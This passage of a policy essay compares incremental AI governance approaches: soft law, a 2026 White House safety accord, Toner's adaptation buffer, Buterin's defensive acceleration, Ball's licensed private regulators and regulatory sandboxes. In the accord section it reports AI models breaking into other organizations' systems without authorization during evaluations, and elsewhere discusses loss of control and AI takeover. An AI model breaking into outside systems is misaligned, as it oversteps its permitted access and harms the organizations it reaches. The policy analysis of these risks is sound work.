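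Cowen also signed the statement, according to Axios. The statement names no policy, and someone who wants to go ahead with AI can still favor studying it and building institutions. It is therefore poor evidence of a split among economists. The people who refused to sign disagree with its organizers much more clearly.

John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution wrote that he was glad no policymaker had steered the steam engine, and that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. The economics blogger Noah Smith made a Hayekian case against steering in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (2026). James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power in 1765, so he couldn't have known whether it would create more jobs than it destroyed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted the end of human radiologists, and then their hiring and pay boomed.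 Smith concludes that doing nothing may be the best policy on jobs for now, but he also calls AI "a very severe security threat" and says that we must act on it. He is probably right to treat jobs and security differently, because a government that misjudges the job market can still help workers later, even if they suffer in the meantime, but it may not get a second chance after misjudging a biological weapon.

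Acemoglu, who helped revise the statement before signing it, thinks steering is possible because societies have chosen between technologies before. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), he told Cowen that Japanese and South Korean carmakers redesigned jobs and created new tasks when they brought in robots, which American companies did not do. When Cowen asked how often automation had lowered overall real wages in rich countries since the Second World War, Acemoglu replied that new tasks were responsible for much of the rise in wages, but that robots did lower pay in jobs such as welding and painting. The carmakers' example shows that employers had a choice, but not that a government could have picked the better option for them in advance, which Smith doubts.

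Andrew McAfee, who has worked with Brynjolfsson on the economics of technology for 15 years, made the clearest case for incremental adaptation. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* (2026), he objects to "upstream governance", by which he means building new rules and institutions before anyone knows what AI's effects will be. He argues that the effects may be mild, existing institutions may cope, and some of the new rules may be bad. He rewrote the letter to ask leaders to build the capabilities "to respond quickly and effectively" to whatever problems AI brings.

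McAfee partly states the premise that AI will spread slowly, since he doubts it will have transformed the economy by 2030. He implies the other two, that leaders can respond before the damage is done and that the damage can be contained. One reader objected that Congress had done nothing about social media's harm to children in well over a decade. McAfee warns in his draft that shocks from AI might come quickly, so his case depends heavily on the capabilities he wants leaders to build. He doesn't say what those capabilities are or who should build them, so his version is about as vague as the one he refused to sign.

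## What do advocates of permissionless innovation and soft law assume?

McAfee did not say who should respond when AI causes trouble. Adam Thierer, the policy analyst who wrote that societies "adapt, and muddle through", argues that customers, companies and courts should handle most problems, and that regulators should rarely act in advance.

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2016, first published in 2014), Thierer asks whether inventors should need officials' approval before they release something new. He says supporters of the precautionary principle think they should, and want developers to prove first that an invention will do no harm. Under permissionless innovation, developers can go ahead unless someone makes a compelling case against the invention, and society deals with problems later, "if any develop". Thierer says this is a default, so governments can still restrict a technology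 if they meet the burden of proof.

Thierer thinks that education, social norms, voluntary self-regulation and existing law, especially the common law that judges develop case by case, almost always work better than new top-down rules. In 2013, for example, the FDA ordered 23andMe to stop marketing health information with its $99 home genetic test. Under Thierer's approach, the company could have kept selling the test while customers learned how far to trust it, and anyone it misled could have sued.

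His main reason is that people learn from mistakes, which a ban stops them from making. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) cites the writer J. Storrs Hall's claim that regulation "clobbered the learning curve" in nuclear power, nanotechnology and aviation. Nuclear power is an awkward example, because few people would accept a full-scale reactor accident as a way to learn.

Thierer also argues that people overrate new dangers because they are nostalgic, the media sell bad news, and interest groups profit from alarm. He is right that panics happen, and his example of exaggerated fears about online predators is fair. But people who are afraid for these reasons may still be right, and companies that sell a technology have an equally good reason to play down its dangers.

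Lawsuits work best when victims can tell who harmed them and the defendant can pay. Thierer himself would weaken this remedy by having governments protect online intermediaries from "punishing liability". He also prefers that individuals and organizations take their own precautions. That works if the people who bear a risk also decide whether to take it, but a hospital can't opt out of an attack by someone else's AI.

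### When does Thierer accept precaution?

Thierer's exceptions matter for AI because they could serve as trigger conditions for drastic measures. He writes that "the threat of tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic harm" could require "at least a light version of the precautionary principle". A table in the book adds "highly probable" to this list. According to the table, precaution generally makes no sense for harms that are improbable, intangible, distant or unclear in timing, reversible, or trivial.

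Many people think an AI catastrophe would be irreversible but is neither highly probable nor immediate. If they are right, it meets some of the conditions for precaution and some of those against it. Thierer says he has in mind worst cases "that meet those criteria", which suggests that a danger must meet all of them. That test is very demanding. A 2% chance of an accident that kills a million people would fail it for being improbable, even though the expected death toll is 20,000.

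Thierer's own examples don't pass his test. He says that governments reasonably restrict uranium and bazookas, but a random buyer of uranium is very unlikely to build a bomb. Governments restrict uranium anyway because a bomb would do so much damage. Thierer seems to accept that a harm can be severe enough to justify restrictions even when it is unlikely, though he doesn't include this in his list.

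He changed the wording when he wrote about AI. In a draft book chapter, *Existential Risks & Global Governance Issues around AI & Robotics*, he wrote that precautionary restraints are most justifiable when harms are probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic "or directly threatening to life and limb". If a harm must meet every condition, the exception covers almost nothing. But the "or" might mean that one condition is enough, and the exception would then cover a large part of the economy, because many ordinary products threaten life and limb.

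For borderline cases, Thierer recommends benefit-cost analysis, which he says generally favors exhausting other options before regulating in advance. Benefit-cost analysis does not generally support that conclusion. In the two-period example, waiting was the best choice when harm persisted and the truth emerged with time. Narayanan and Kapoor, who share many of Thierer's conclusions, doubt that anyone can do such calculations for an AI catastrophe.

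Thierer's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), a study for the free-market think tank R Street Institute, recommends constant communication and cooperation to head off risks "as they develop". The R Street summary calls a worldwide AI regulator unwise and unlikely to work. It calls bans and pauses largely futile because no major power will give up AI while its adversaries advance. That objection is about feasibility, so it would apply even to a danger that met all of Thierer's conditions. But he also accepts that treaties and sanctions can help against some malicious uses, as they did with nuclear and chemical weapons, so major powers do sometimes accept limits.

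### The pacing problem

Thierer's other argument against relying on formal law is that technology tends to change faster than the laws that govern it. This is called the pacing problem, a term that Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert used as the subtitle of a 2011 book. A legislature has to hold hearings, draft a bill and pass it. An agency then writes detailed rules, and companies may challenge them in court. If this takes five years, the rules could be written for a kind of AI that hardly anyone still uses.

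In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, Thierer (2022) argues that agencies are overwhelmed too, and that soft law is filling the gap. Soft law consists of standards, codes and commitments that set expectations but that governments cannot directly enforce. A Mercatus Center list includes informal consultations, certifications, codes of conduct and sandboxes, which let companies try products under special rules. An industry group can revise a code at its next meeting, while a legislature may not revisit a statute for decades.

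Hagemann, Huddleston and Thierer, in *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (2018), conclude that soft law will become the norm for a great many technologies "for better or worse". This is a forecast that could be right even if soft law works badly. Marchant does recommend soft law in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, though without much enthusiasm. Borrowing Churchill's remark about democracy, he suggests that it may be the worst form of governance except for all the others.

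In his book, Thierer complains just as often that government acts too early, for example when officials explore rules for drones and wearable devices that have "barely made it out of the cradle". He quotes the technology consultant Larry Downes, who says that lawmakers are increasingly "putting on the brakes" even as consumers move faster. The two complaints are compatible, because when law changes slowly, a city may have no rule for a new danger while its old taxi rules keep out a better taxi service.

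The pacing problem is also a reason to start writing laws earlier, which is the opposite of Thierer's conclusion. Suppose a law takes four years to write, serious harm appears two years after a product's release, and the product is too entrenched to change after five years. A legislature that waits for the harm will have its law in year six, a year too late. It could instead turn to soft law, which might be ready in months, or start writing the law at the product's release and have it in year four.

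The usual argument against earlier law is Collingridge's, that lawmakers don't yet know what to prohibit. This is a good objection to detailed rules, but governments could still prepare powers they will probably need whatever happens, such as the authority to inspect a company's test results. The pacing problem alone is therefore not enough to decide between soft law and earlier law. The choice depends on how much lawmakers can know in advance and how much damage society can tolerate while it waits.

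Thierer accepts that soft law won't be enough for genuine existential threats, and that the forces that slow other laws may also slow the hard law needed against them. He therefore seems committed to asking for that hard law before such a threat is obvious.

The pacing argument also conflicts with the "AI as normal technology" program. Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly relaxed because they expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adjust, while advocates of soft law assume that legal institutions can't keep up. Both could be right if companies, customers and courts adapt faster than legislatures. But a politician who says both that there is no hurry and that legislation would come too late needs to explain how the two claims fit together.

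### Does soft law work?

There is more evidence about how much soft law exists than about what it achieves. A team at Arizona State University searched worldwide for AI soft-law programs published by the end of 2019 and found 634. *Soft law 2.0* reports that the team recorded 14 characteristics of each program. About 90% of the programs dated from 2017 to 2019, according to Tech Monitor.

According to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Marchant found that roughly 190 AI soft law programs, only about 30% of those they studied, publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. The share with real enforcement is probably smaller, because an implementation mechanism might only be a committee that explains the principles to staff. But some organizations may enforce their codes without saying so publicly.

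The survey does not measure whether codes changed anyone's behavior, so a strict code that nobody follows would look better in it than a vague one that changed an industry. It also ends three years before ChatGPT was released. It is good evidence that people write AI principles much faster than they build ways to apply them, but it can't show whether companies with a code cause less harm than companies without one.

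According to Gutierrez (2021), in *Transitioning From Ideas to Action*, the most cited weakness of soft law is that it relies on aligned incentives. A company has good reason to follow a code against chatbots that insult customers, because insulted customers leave, but much less reason to follow one that delays a profitable model to protect people who aren't its customers. Soft law is therefore likely to work best where companies would have behaved fairly well anyway.

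Marchant argues that others can enforce soft law indirectly, and gives stem-cell research as an example. If journals refuse to publish work that breaks a field's guidelines, scientists have a strong reason to follow the guidelines even though no court would enforce them. An AI developer that keeps its research secret doesn't need journals. It may need insurers, investors and large customers, but they can only punish violations they hear about.

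Eliantonio (2023), in *Introduction to Research Handbook on Soft Law*, notes that soft law is quick to adopt and amend but may lack a clear chain of accountability and exclude parliaments and the public from decisions. If an industry committee writes bad AI guidelines, for example, voters can't remove its members as they could remove legislators.

### The White House Accord

The United States is now testing soft law on the most powerful AI systems. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Companies should run internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they might break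 into other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, an external auditor should assess them independently, and an independent board committee should oversee all of this and make sure problems get fixed.

Marchant had described this kind of arrangement years earlier in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, where he counts oversight systems within a corporate board as "process soft law". He calls soft law inherently imperfect because governments can't directly enforce it, but presents it as a way to fill the gap, at least in the short term.

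The Accord originally had no dates. On December 3, the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to some, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Most of the promises are easy to meet on paper:

| Deadline | Promise | The least that might satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Giving existing staff a new title |
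| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Signing a contract |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | A plan with distant dates |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Weak standards |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | Trying to arrange a meeting |

The companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the Accord, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

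Companies also face some pressure from outside the Accord's text. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force that oversees the Accord, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is one of its vice chairs. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that falsely advertised an independent audit might face legal action. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that in October the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The Accord also leaves room for later laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

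The Accord is good evidence for one claim about soft law, that it is fast. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without authorization during evaluations, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. The signers addressed this problem less than two months after Meta's disclosure in early August. Congress would have been very unlikely to pass a statute in that time. But the pacing problem doesn't fully explain the lack of a statute. Law can also be late because those in power don't want it, and Trump had pushed back on calls for new AI safety rules.

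There is much less reason to think the Accord will restrain a company when safety is expensive. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Someone inside the company had already noticed the danger, but nobody was both able and willing to make the executives act. A new monitoring team won't change that unless the board committee backs it against the executives.

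The White House had obtained a similar promise in July 2023, when seven companies agreed to test their AI systems before release, partly with independent experts, according to the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The recent incidents happened during testing, so a company could have kept that promise and still had its model break into someone else's computers. The 2026 version covers training as well as deployment, which is the kind of correction that supporters of soft law hope for. But it came after the models had reached outside systems, and it still relies on the companies to check themselves.

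### Stated, implied or absent

| | Reversibility | Warning time | Speed of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thierer | Stated, with an exception | Implied | Implied for the public, denied for lawmakers |
| Marchant on soft law | Implied | Implied | Denied for lawmakers |
| White House Accord | Implied | Implied | Absent |

Thierer states the reversibility premise when he says that society can address problems later, except for irreversible catastrophe. He doesn't say how officials would recognize such a catastrophe in time. Elsewhere in the book he asks for "clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothesized, harm" before officials restrict a technology, but the first such evidence of an irreversible catastrophe could be the catastrophe itself. In the draft chapter on AI, he allows one or two countries to act when national security threats are "clearer and more immediate". This assumes that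 threats will become clear early enough for countries to act before the damage is done. A harm that looked improbable and distant until it was irreversible would count against this assumption.

He also assumes that people will adapt before a technology does too much damage, while arguing that lawmakers will be too slow. Marchant's argument holds only if the harms stay bearable while soft law fills the gap, and if someone notices them early enough to write a code. The Accord's signers assume that monitors will find problems and that the company can then fix them. A serious incident at a company that had met every deadline, and whose auditor had found nothing wrong, would be strong evidence against that assumption. A missed deadline that had no consequences for the company would be weaker evidence, but anyone can check for that in January.

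## Why do some people worried about AI catastrophe still prefer decentralized adaptation?

Thierer would restrict a technology in advance only if its dangers passed a demanding test. Some writers who think AI's dangers could well pass that test still don't want one authority in charge of the response. They also fear that a government or company might misuse the power to prevent a catastrophe.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher, sat on OpenAI's board when it fired chief executive Sam Altman in 2023. She took the word "dynamism" from Virginia Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), where it means a preference for decentralized experiment and correction over central direction. Postrel contrasted it with "stasis", which values stability and control. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), Toner sees stasis in several popular safety proposals, such as licenses for training the most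 advanced models and plans that would leave only one leading AI project. She helped run two workshops in August 2023 on how licensing could work, and concluded that it wasn't feasible, at least then.

Toner's least favorite example is a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that would destroy civilization, and Bostrom writes that a general ability to survive such inventions would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world. Toner thinks we are probably doomed anyway if black balls exist. She also argues that people who plan for them neglect how bad the plans would be in a world without black balls, and that many dangers are gray, meaning the outcome depends on how society handles them. Her argument is a good reason not to assume the worst about every technology, but it is less helpful to a government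 that has to decide whether a particular AI system is gray or black before anyone builds it.

Toner wouldn't call a world dynamic if AI systems ran everything and people were dead or powerless, however inventive its economy was. She also wouldn't count it as success to avoid that outcome by massively concentrating power. She says she doesn't really have solutions, but she likes transparency rules, whistleblower protection, outside audits and open models, with some delay before developers openly release the most advanced ones.

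### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that AI could make it much easier for terrorists and criminals to hack infrastructure or release new biological weapons, and that a single attack might kill millions. She rejects only the conclusion that governments must keep models with these capabilities away from most people indefinitely.

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Toner thinks such controls would have to become ever stricter as a given level of performance gets cheaper to reach, even though the best models keep getting more expensive to train. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. Toner asks readers to imagine that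 the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors would begin by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. Once tests reveal the capability in a few companies' models, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do, and can prepare until cheaper models catch up.

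Suppose a leading model learns to break into the control systems that water utilities use. Testers notice two months later, and fourteen months after the model gained the ability, anyone can download one that does the same. The utilities have twelve months to prepare. If they need eighteen months to replace their weakest equipment, they will be exposed for six months. Toner would lengthen this buffer by starting it earlier and ending it later. If forecasters saw the ability coming three months before it appeared, and developers held back open models for three extra months, the utilities would have twenty months and could finish in time.

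For cybersecurity, she suggests helping infrastructure operators rework their defenses and building the best models' abilities into defensive software before attackers have those abilities. For biological attacks, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing antivirals that work on many viruses. She says these are only sketches and that she isn't an expert in either field. But she thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices create known pathogens.

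The buffer exists only while a few developers have the best models and keep them private, so this decentralized response depends on a temporary concentration of power. Toner accepts that, and reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when she presses them, want a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own view. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how long the restrictions should last and how strict they should be.

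### Avoidance, defense and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues divide AI policies into two kinds. The first changes which capabilities developers create or who can use them, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests or by releasing it in stages. The second, which they call adaptation, reduces the resulting harm without changing the capabilities or who can use them.

The running example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing personal emails to employees of an arms manufacturer to try to break into its computers. *Avoidance* makes the attempt harder or less attractive. For example, the company could hide its employees' names and contact details. *Defense* makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company could train its staff, install software that flags suspicious messages, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval.

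The criminal may get in anyway and sell the weapon designs to a foreign state. *Remedy* limits the resulting damage. The company could plant false documents among the real ones in advance. The government could also make it less tempting for engineers to work for the foreign state, which may need their unwritten knowledge to use the designs.

The effects of these measures multiply. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defense halves the success rate, and remedy halves the damage from each success, total damage falls to an eighth. But AI also makes attempts easier to make, and a criminal who sends eight times as many emails brings the damage back to its original level.

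Bernardi and colleagues want to combine adaptation with restrictions, and they recommend staged release because it gives society more time. They acknowledge that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some damage could be permanent if a harm goes unchecked "even temporarily". Societies took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its harms, even though smoking, unlike AI, didn't change every few months.

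The paper's framework is least convincing when applied to loss of control. The paper describes institutions handing over more and more decisions because AI seems more efficient, until people can no longer oversee the results. As avoidance, a government could keep AI out of certain high-stakes roles until it has proved trustworthy. As a remedy, an agency could remove harmful AI decision-makers, much as antitrust agencies break up harmful arrangements between companies, but that works only if the agency can still overrule the AI. Under defense, the paper also lists ensuring that AI systems act as people wish even where people can't supervise them. This is alignment, which changes the AI itself, so the most important protection in the example isn't downstream.

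### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, is much more enthusiastic about technology than most people who fear superintelligent AI. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he wrote that delaying technology usually does enormous harm, but that AI is different because it is a new kind of mind that could overtake ours. He proposed speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without giving more power to a central authority. He called this "d/acc", in which "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential.

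Buterin thinks decentralization is easier to sustain when defense is strong. Switzerland could give so much power to its cantons partly because its mountains made it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, people either live with constant danger or accept a protector who may never give up power.

He would speed up four kinds of defense:

| Kind of defense | Technologies he favors |
|---|---|
| Physical | Infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail |
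| Biological | Cleaner indoor air, wastewater monitoring, vaccines that local facilities can make |
| Cyber | Secure chips, hardened operating systems, cryptography that protects privacy |
| Information | Prediction markets, and fact-checks that people across the political spectrum approve |

Most of these measures would be worth having even if the fears about AI turned out to be unfounded. An air filter, for example, works against a virus whether it came from an animal or was made with help from AI.

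Buterin also fears that AI could concentrate power. In the past, even a despot could watch only so many people and needed soldiers to obey him. AI can analyze everyone's messages, and robot soldiers won't refuse to fire on a crowd, so a bad regime might last forever. He complains that too many plans to save the world give a small group extreme and opaque power. One of his examples is the OpenAI board, which included Toner when it fired Altman.

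Buterin also ran social media polls asking whether people would prefer one group to have a monopoly on advanced AI for a decade or everyone to wait ten years for it. A majority chose the delay in all nine cases. The respondents are not a representative sample of the public, and the result supports a pause at least as strongly as it supports decentralized adaptation.

He also does not think that competition alone will keep AI decentralized. It took deliberate effort for the Ethereum community to reduce the share of its network running on one dominant program from over 70% to under 45%. If AI systems can improve themselves, he writes, the strongest may pull ahead quickly, and once AI is more powerful than people, nothing could restore the balance. His preferred solution is for people to merge with AI, beginning with brain-computer interfaces and perhaps ending with uploaded minds. He admits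 that some people worry about this because it is irreversible, which also makes it a poor fit with a strategy of small, correctable steps.

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) says the most compelling criticism is that building all these defenses might be realistic over fifty years, but some people expect superintelligence in about six. He responded by adding legal liability and, if that proved too weak, a way to temporarily cut the world's computing power. He suggests, among other things, making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. That would give a data center a strong reason to improve its security. But it would also make a small hospital liable for an attack in which it was itself a victim, and the hospital probably couldn't pay.

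He calls both measures stopgaps because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. His 2026 plans for Ethereum and AI, which Erdscribe summarizes, include tools for running language models on one's own hardware. Running models this way protects people from surveillance, but it also leaves no company able to watch for misuse.

### Licensing the regulators

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, uses Lindblom's phrase in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). He calls understanding and controlling AI a "muddle through" problem that people will solve piecemeal and probably never perfectly. But he thinks policing harmful uses, which Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize, isn't enough. If AI agents committed 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to chase each one, while the developer might have had little obligation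 to prevent them. He therefore wants to govern the companies that build the most advanced models.

Ball doesn't want a central regulator to do it. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, and a single agency would give them one place to lobby. They might ask it to require, for example, that a licensed professional review any AI work that competes with their own. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts in the open. He also points out that government agencies adopt technology slowly and often lack money, including the agency that enforces American export controls on AI chips.

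Those export controls are Ball's best evidence that central control tends to grow. They began in October 2022 as narrow limits on what China could buy. Within about two years, after smuggling and workarounds, the Biden administration was trying to regulate the spread of advanced chips and models worldwide. Because this happened, it supports Toner's worry about increasingly invasive controls better than her uranium story does. But it is a single case, and Ball thinks the controls worked reasonably well.

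Ball proposes that the government license private regulators rather than AI models. Several regulators would compete, and a developer could choose to join one, meet its safety standards and submit to its audits. In return, victims couldn't sue the developer in tort over what customers did with its models. According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a LessWrong post about the scheme, a reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developer would lose this protection, and the government could revoke the license of a regulator that ignored violations.

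Ball's *Putting Private Governance into Action*, an earlier version of the proposal, extended the protection to all tort liability. The later paper limits it to liability for misuse by customers. If a company's own model escaped during testing and defrauded people, the victims could still sue the company.

The scheme is voluntary, so a careless developer might stay out and risk being sued. Leicht points out in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* that developers will join only if they fear lawsuits, which gives the scheme's supporters a reason to leave a bad liability system unreformed. A reader of Ball's blog made nearly the opposite complaint, that companies need the threat of lawsuits to make them consider risks no rule covers. Ball replied that for harms above a certain size, the protection from lawsuits could shrink to a presumption that the developer had been careful,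 which victims could try to disprove. That would be a clear improvement, since an auditor's mistake matters most when the harm is enormous.

The Dispatch describes California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, as the first bill to adopt private AI governance. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) present a new version of the proposal that Ball credits as his main inspiration. They warn that if governments rely too heavily on industry for technical standards, private actors will make value judgments that belong to the public.

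Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, also stresses the government's role. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* argues that private oversight has no consequences without liability law, and that licensing separates such oversight from self-regulation. The White House Accord's audits are weak by that standard because they carry no penalties. This doesn't establish whether Ball would still defend every term of his 2025 scheme in 2026, but the public powers it depends on have become more prominent in the debate.

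### What if defense loses?

All these proposals could fail if attacking is much easier than defending. Patching a program may take days, but replacing the equipment in thousands of hospitals takes years. A misaligned superintelligence would be worse, because it might find an attack no defender had imagined.

Toner largely concedes this. She doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She also says that her argument doesn't cover AI takeover, because people have long experience with dangerous tools reaching bad actors but none with machines more capable than themselves. She is more open to controls on the most advanced systems to prevent a takeover. Export controls can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they could limit who builds a cluster of several hundred thousand chips.

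In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the *AI 2027* scenario makes the leading AI much more capable but leaves everyone else's abilities roughly the same. He prefers defenses that protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") to ones that try to catch every attacker ("hunt down all the wolves"), because the second kind relies on central surveillance, which a powerful AI could take over and use against people.

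A commenter on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong discussion of his post, asked why nobody would have built such defenses already. Even after COVID-19, the commenter wrote, governments didn't shut down risky virus research, let alone invest massively in defenses that would work fast. This seems to me the hardest objection for d/acc, because even if the technology could work, people may not pay for it in time. Buterin's answer is better ways to fund projects that benefit everyone, which he has tried mainly in the Ethereum community. The defenses would also be much less reassuring if the potential attackers had designed them.

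Bernardi and colleagues can correctly reply that they never claimed adaptation would be enough by itself, but this leaves the worst cases to the restrictions they expect to become less practical. Ball says that absolute control over AI isn't available, so governance should aim for "a modicum of order". That is a fair answer to people who want total control, but it leaves open whether a modicum would be enough against a system trying to escape control. Ball does want developers to invest in alignment and control research.

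On the three premises, these authors are more explicit than most incrementalists:

| | Reversibility | Warning time | Speed of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner | Implied for misuse, not assumed for takeover | Stated | Stated |
| Buterin | Stated for most technology, denied for superintelligence | Implied | Implied |
| Bernardi and colleagues | Stated, with exceptions | Stated | Stated |
| Ball | Implied | Stated | Denied for government, implied for private regulators |

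Ball's premise about warning time is nearly the same as Toner's. He says watching the most advanced models gives governments a "preview" of what many more people will soon have, and he estimates that a given capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in two years.

Toner says the most damaging event for this premise would be the discovery of a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Attackers and defenders would then get the capability on the same day, leaving no buffer to use. Buterin's case would be weakened if attackers repeatedly defeated the best available defenses. Failures at organizations that never installed those defenses would show only that adoption was slow. Ball's scheme would be in doubt if a developer passed every audit and its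 model still enabled a disaster that a competent auditor should have foreseen.

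## Can laws be designed to adapt as AI changes?

Thierer and Marchant prefer soft law partly because legislatures pass statutes slowly and then leave them unchanged for decades. Legislators can partly address this by including ways to correct a statute in the statute itself. They can set up a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a product under relaxed rules while a regulator watches. They can also add a sunset clause, which gives the law an expiry date, or require reviews on a fixed schedule.

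### Testing under relaxed rules

In the European Union, a developer can test an AI system in a regulatory sandbox before selling it. According to the current text of the law, given in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the developer and a national authority agree on a plan, and the developer then tests the system under supervision for a limited time, sometimes on real users. The AI Act's rules still apply, but if the developer follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, no authority can fine it for infringing the Act. Anyone the test injures can still sue. If a significant risk appears and nobody can reduce it, the authority can suspend the test or stop it permanently.

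After a developer leaves the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on what the developer did and learned. Bodies that certify products must give the report some weight, but Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft implementing regulation* explains that under the Commission's draft rules it doesn't have the legal effect of a declaration of conformity. The public can see the report only if the authority and the developer both agree. The authority must also publish yearly reports covering incidents, lessons and possible changes to the Act. The Commission considers these reports "where appropriate", so a useful lesson from a sandbox may never lead to a change in the law.

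Every member state originally had to have a sandbox running by August 2, 2026. EPRS's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, noted in April that the Commission hadn't yet adopted the detailed rules. It also warned that some authorities would have more resources than others and that developers might choose the least strict sandbox. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then moved the deadline to August 2, 2027. It also allows the EU's AI Office to open a sandbox for the systems it supervises, which would give developers of those systems less opportunity to choose a more lenient one.

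American programs go further because they can set rules aside. Utah's 2024 AI law lets a company negotiate with a state office for reduced fines or time to fix a violation before any penalty. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, lets companies test systems without some of the licenses or approvals they would otherwise need. These companies must send the state quarterly reports on performance, risks and user feedback. The state can't waive the act's core prohibitions, such as the ban on AI designed to encourage self-harm.

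Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, a bill from September 2025, would apply the idea to federal regulations. A company would ask the White House's science office for a waiver, explain how it would handle the risks, and report harmful incidents. Congress would receive regular reports on the waivers, and these could lead it to repeal the waived rules for everyone. The British government proposed a similar scheme, the AI Growth Lab, in October 2025. It would suspend or modify individual rules for a limited time and could make successful changes permanent, but it would not change protections such as workers' rights and safety.

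| Program | Who runs it | What it relaxes | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | National authorities, possibly the AI Office | Fines under the Act | Set in each plan |
| Utah | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | Penalties, as agreed | Two years |
| Texas | Department of Information Resources | Licenses and some state rules | Three years, with possible extensions |
| AI Growth Lab (proposed) | Government or existing regulators | Individual rules | Not settled in the proposal |
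| SANDBOX Act (bill) | White House science office | Federal regulations | Ten years |

The SANDBOX Act would grant two-year waivers that could be renewed four times, for a total of ten years, which is a strange length for an experiment. By the end, a company might have millions of customers and a strong interest in never returning to the old rules. The government would then have helped to create the entrenchment problem that Collingridge described.

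In January 2026 Utah began a pilot that let the company Doctronic use AI to renew routine prescriptions, with doctors checking the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. If the doctors found no errors among 250, the state could rule out an error rate above about 1.2% with 95% confidence. But an error rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 errors in a million renewals, so the state would have to keep looking for errors after the doctors stopped checking every case.

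### What the British financial sandbox achieved

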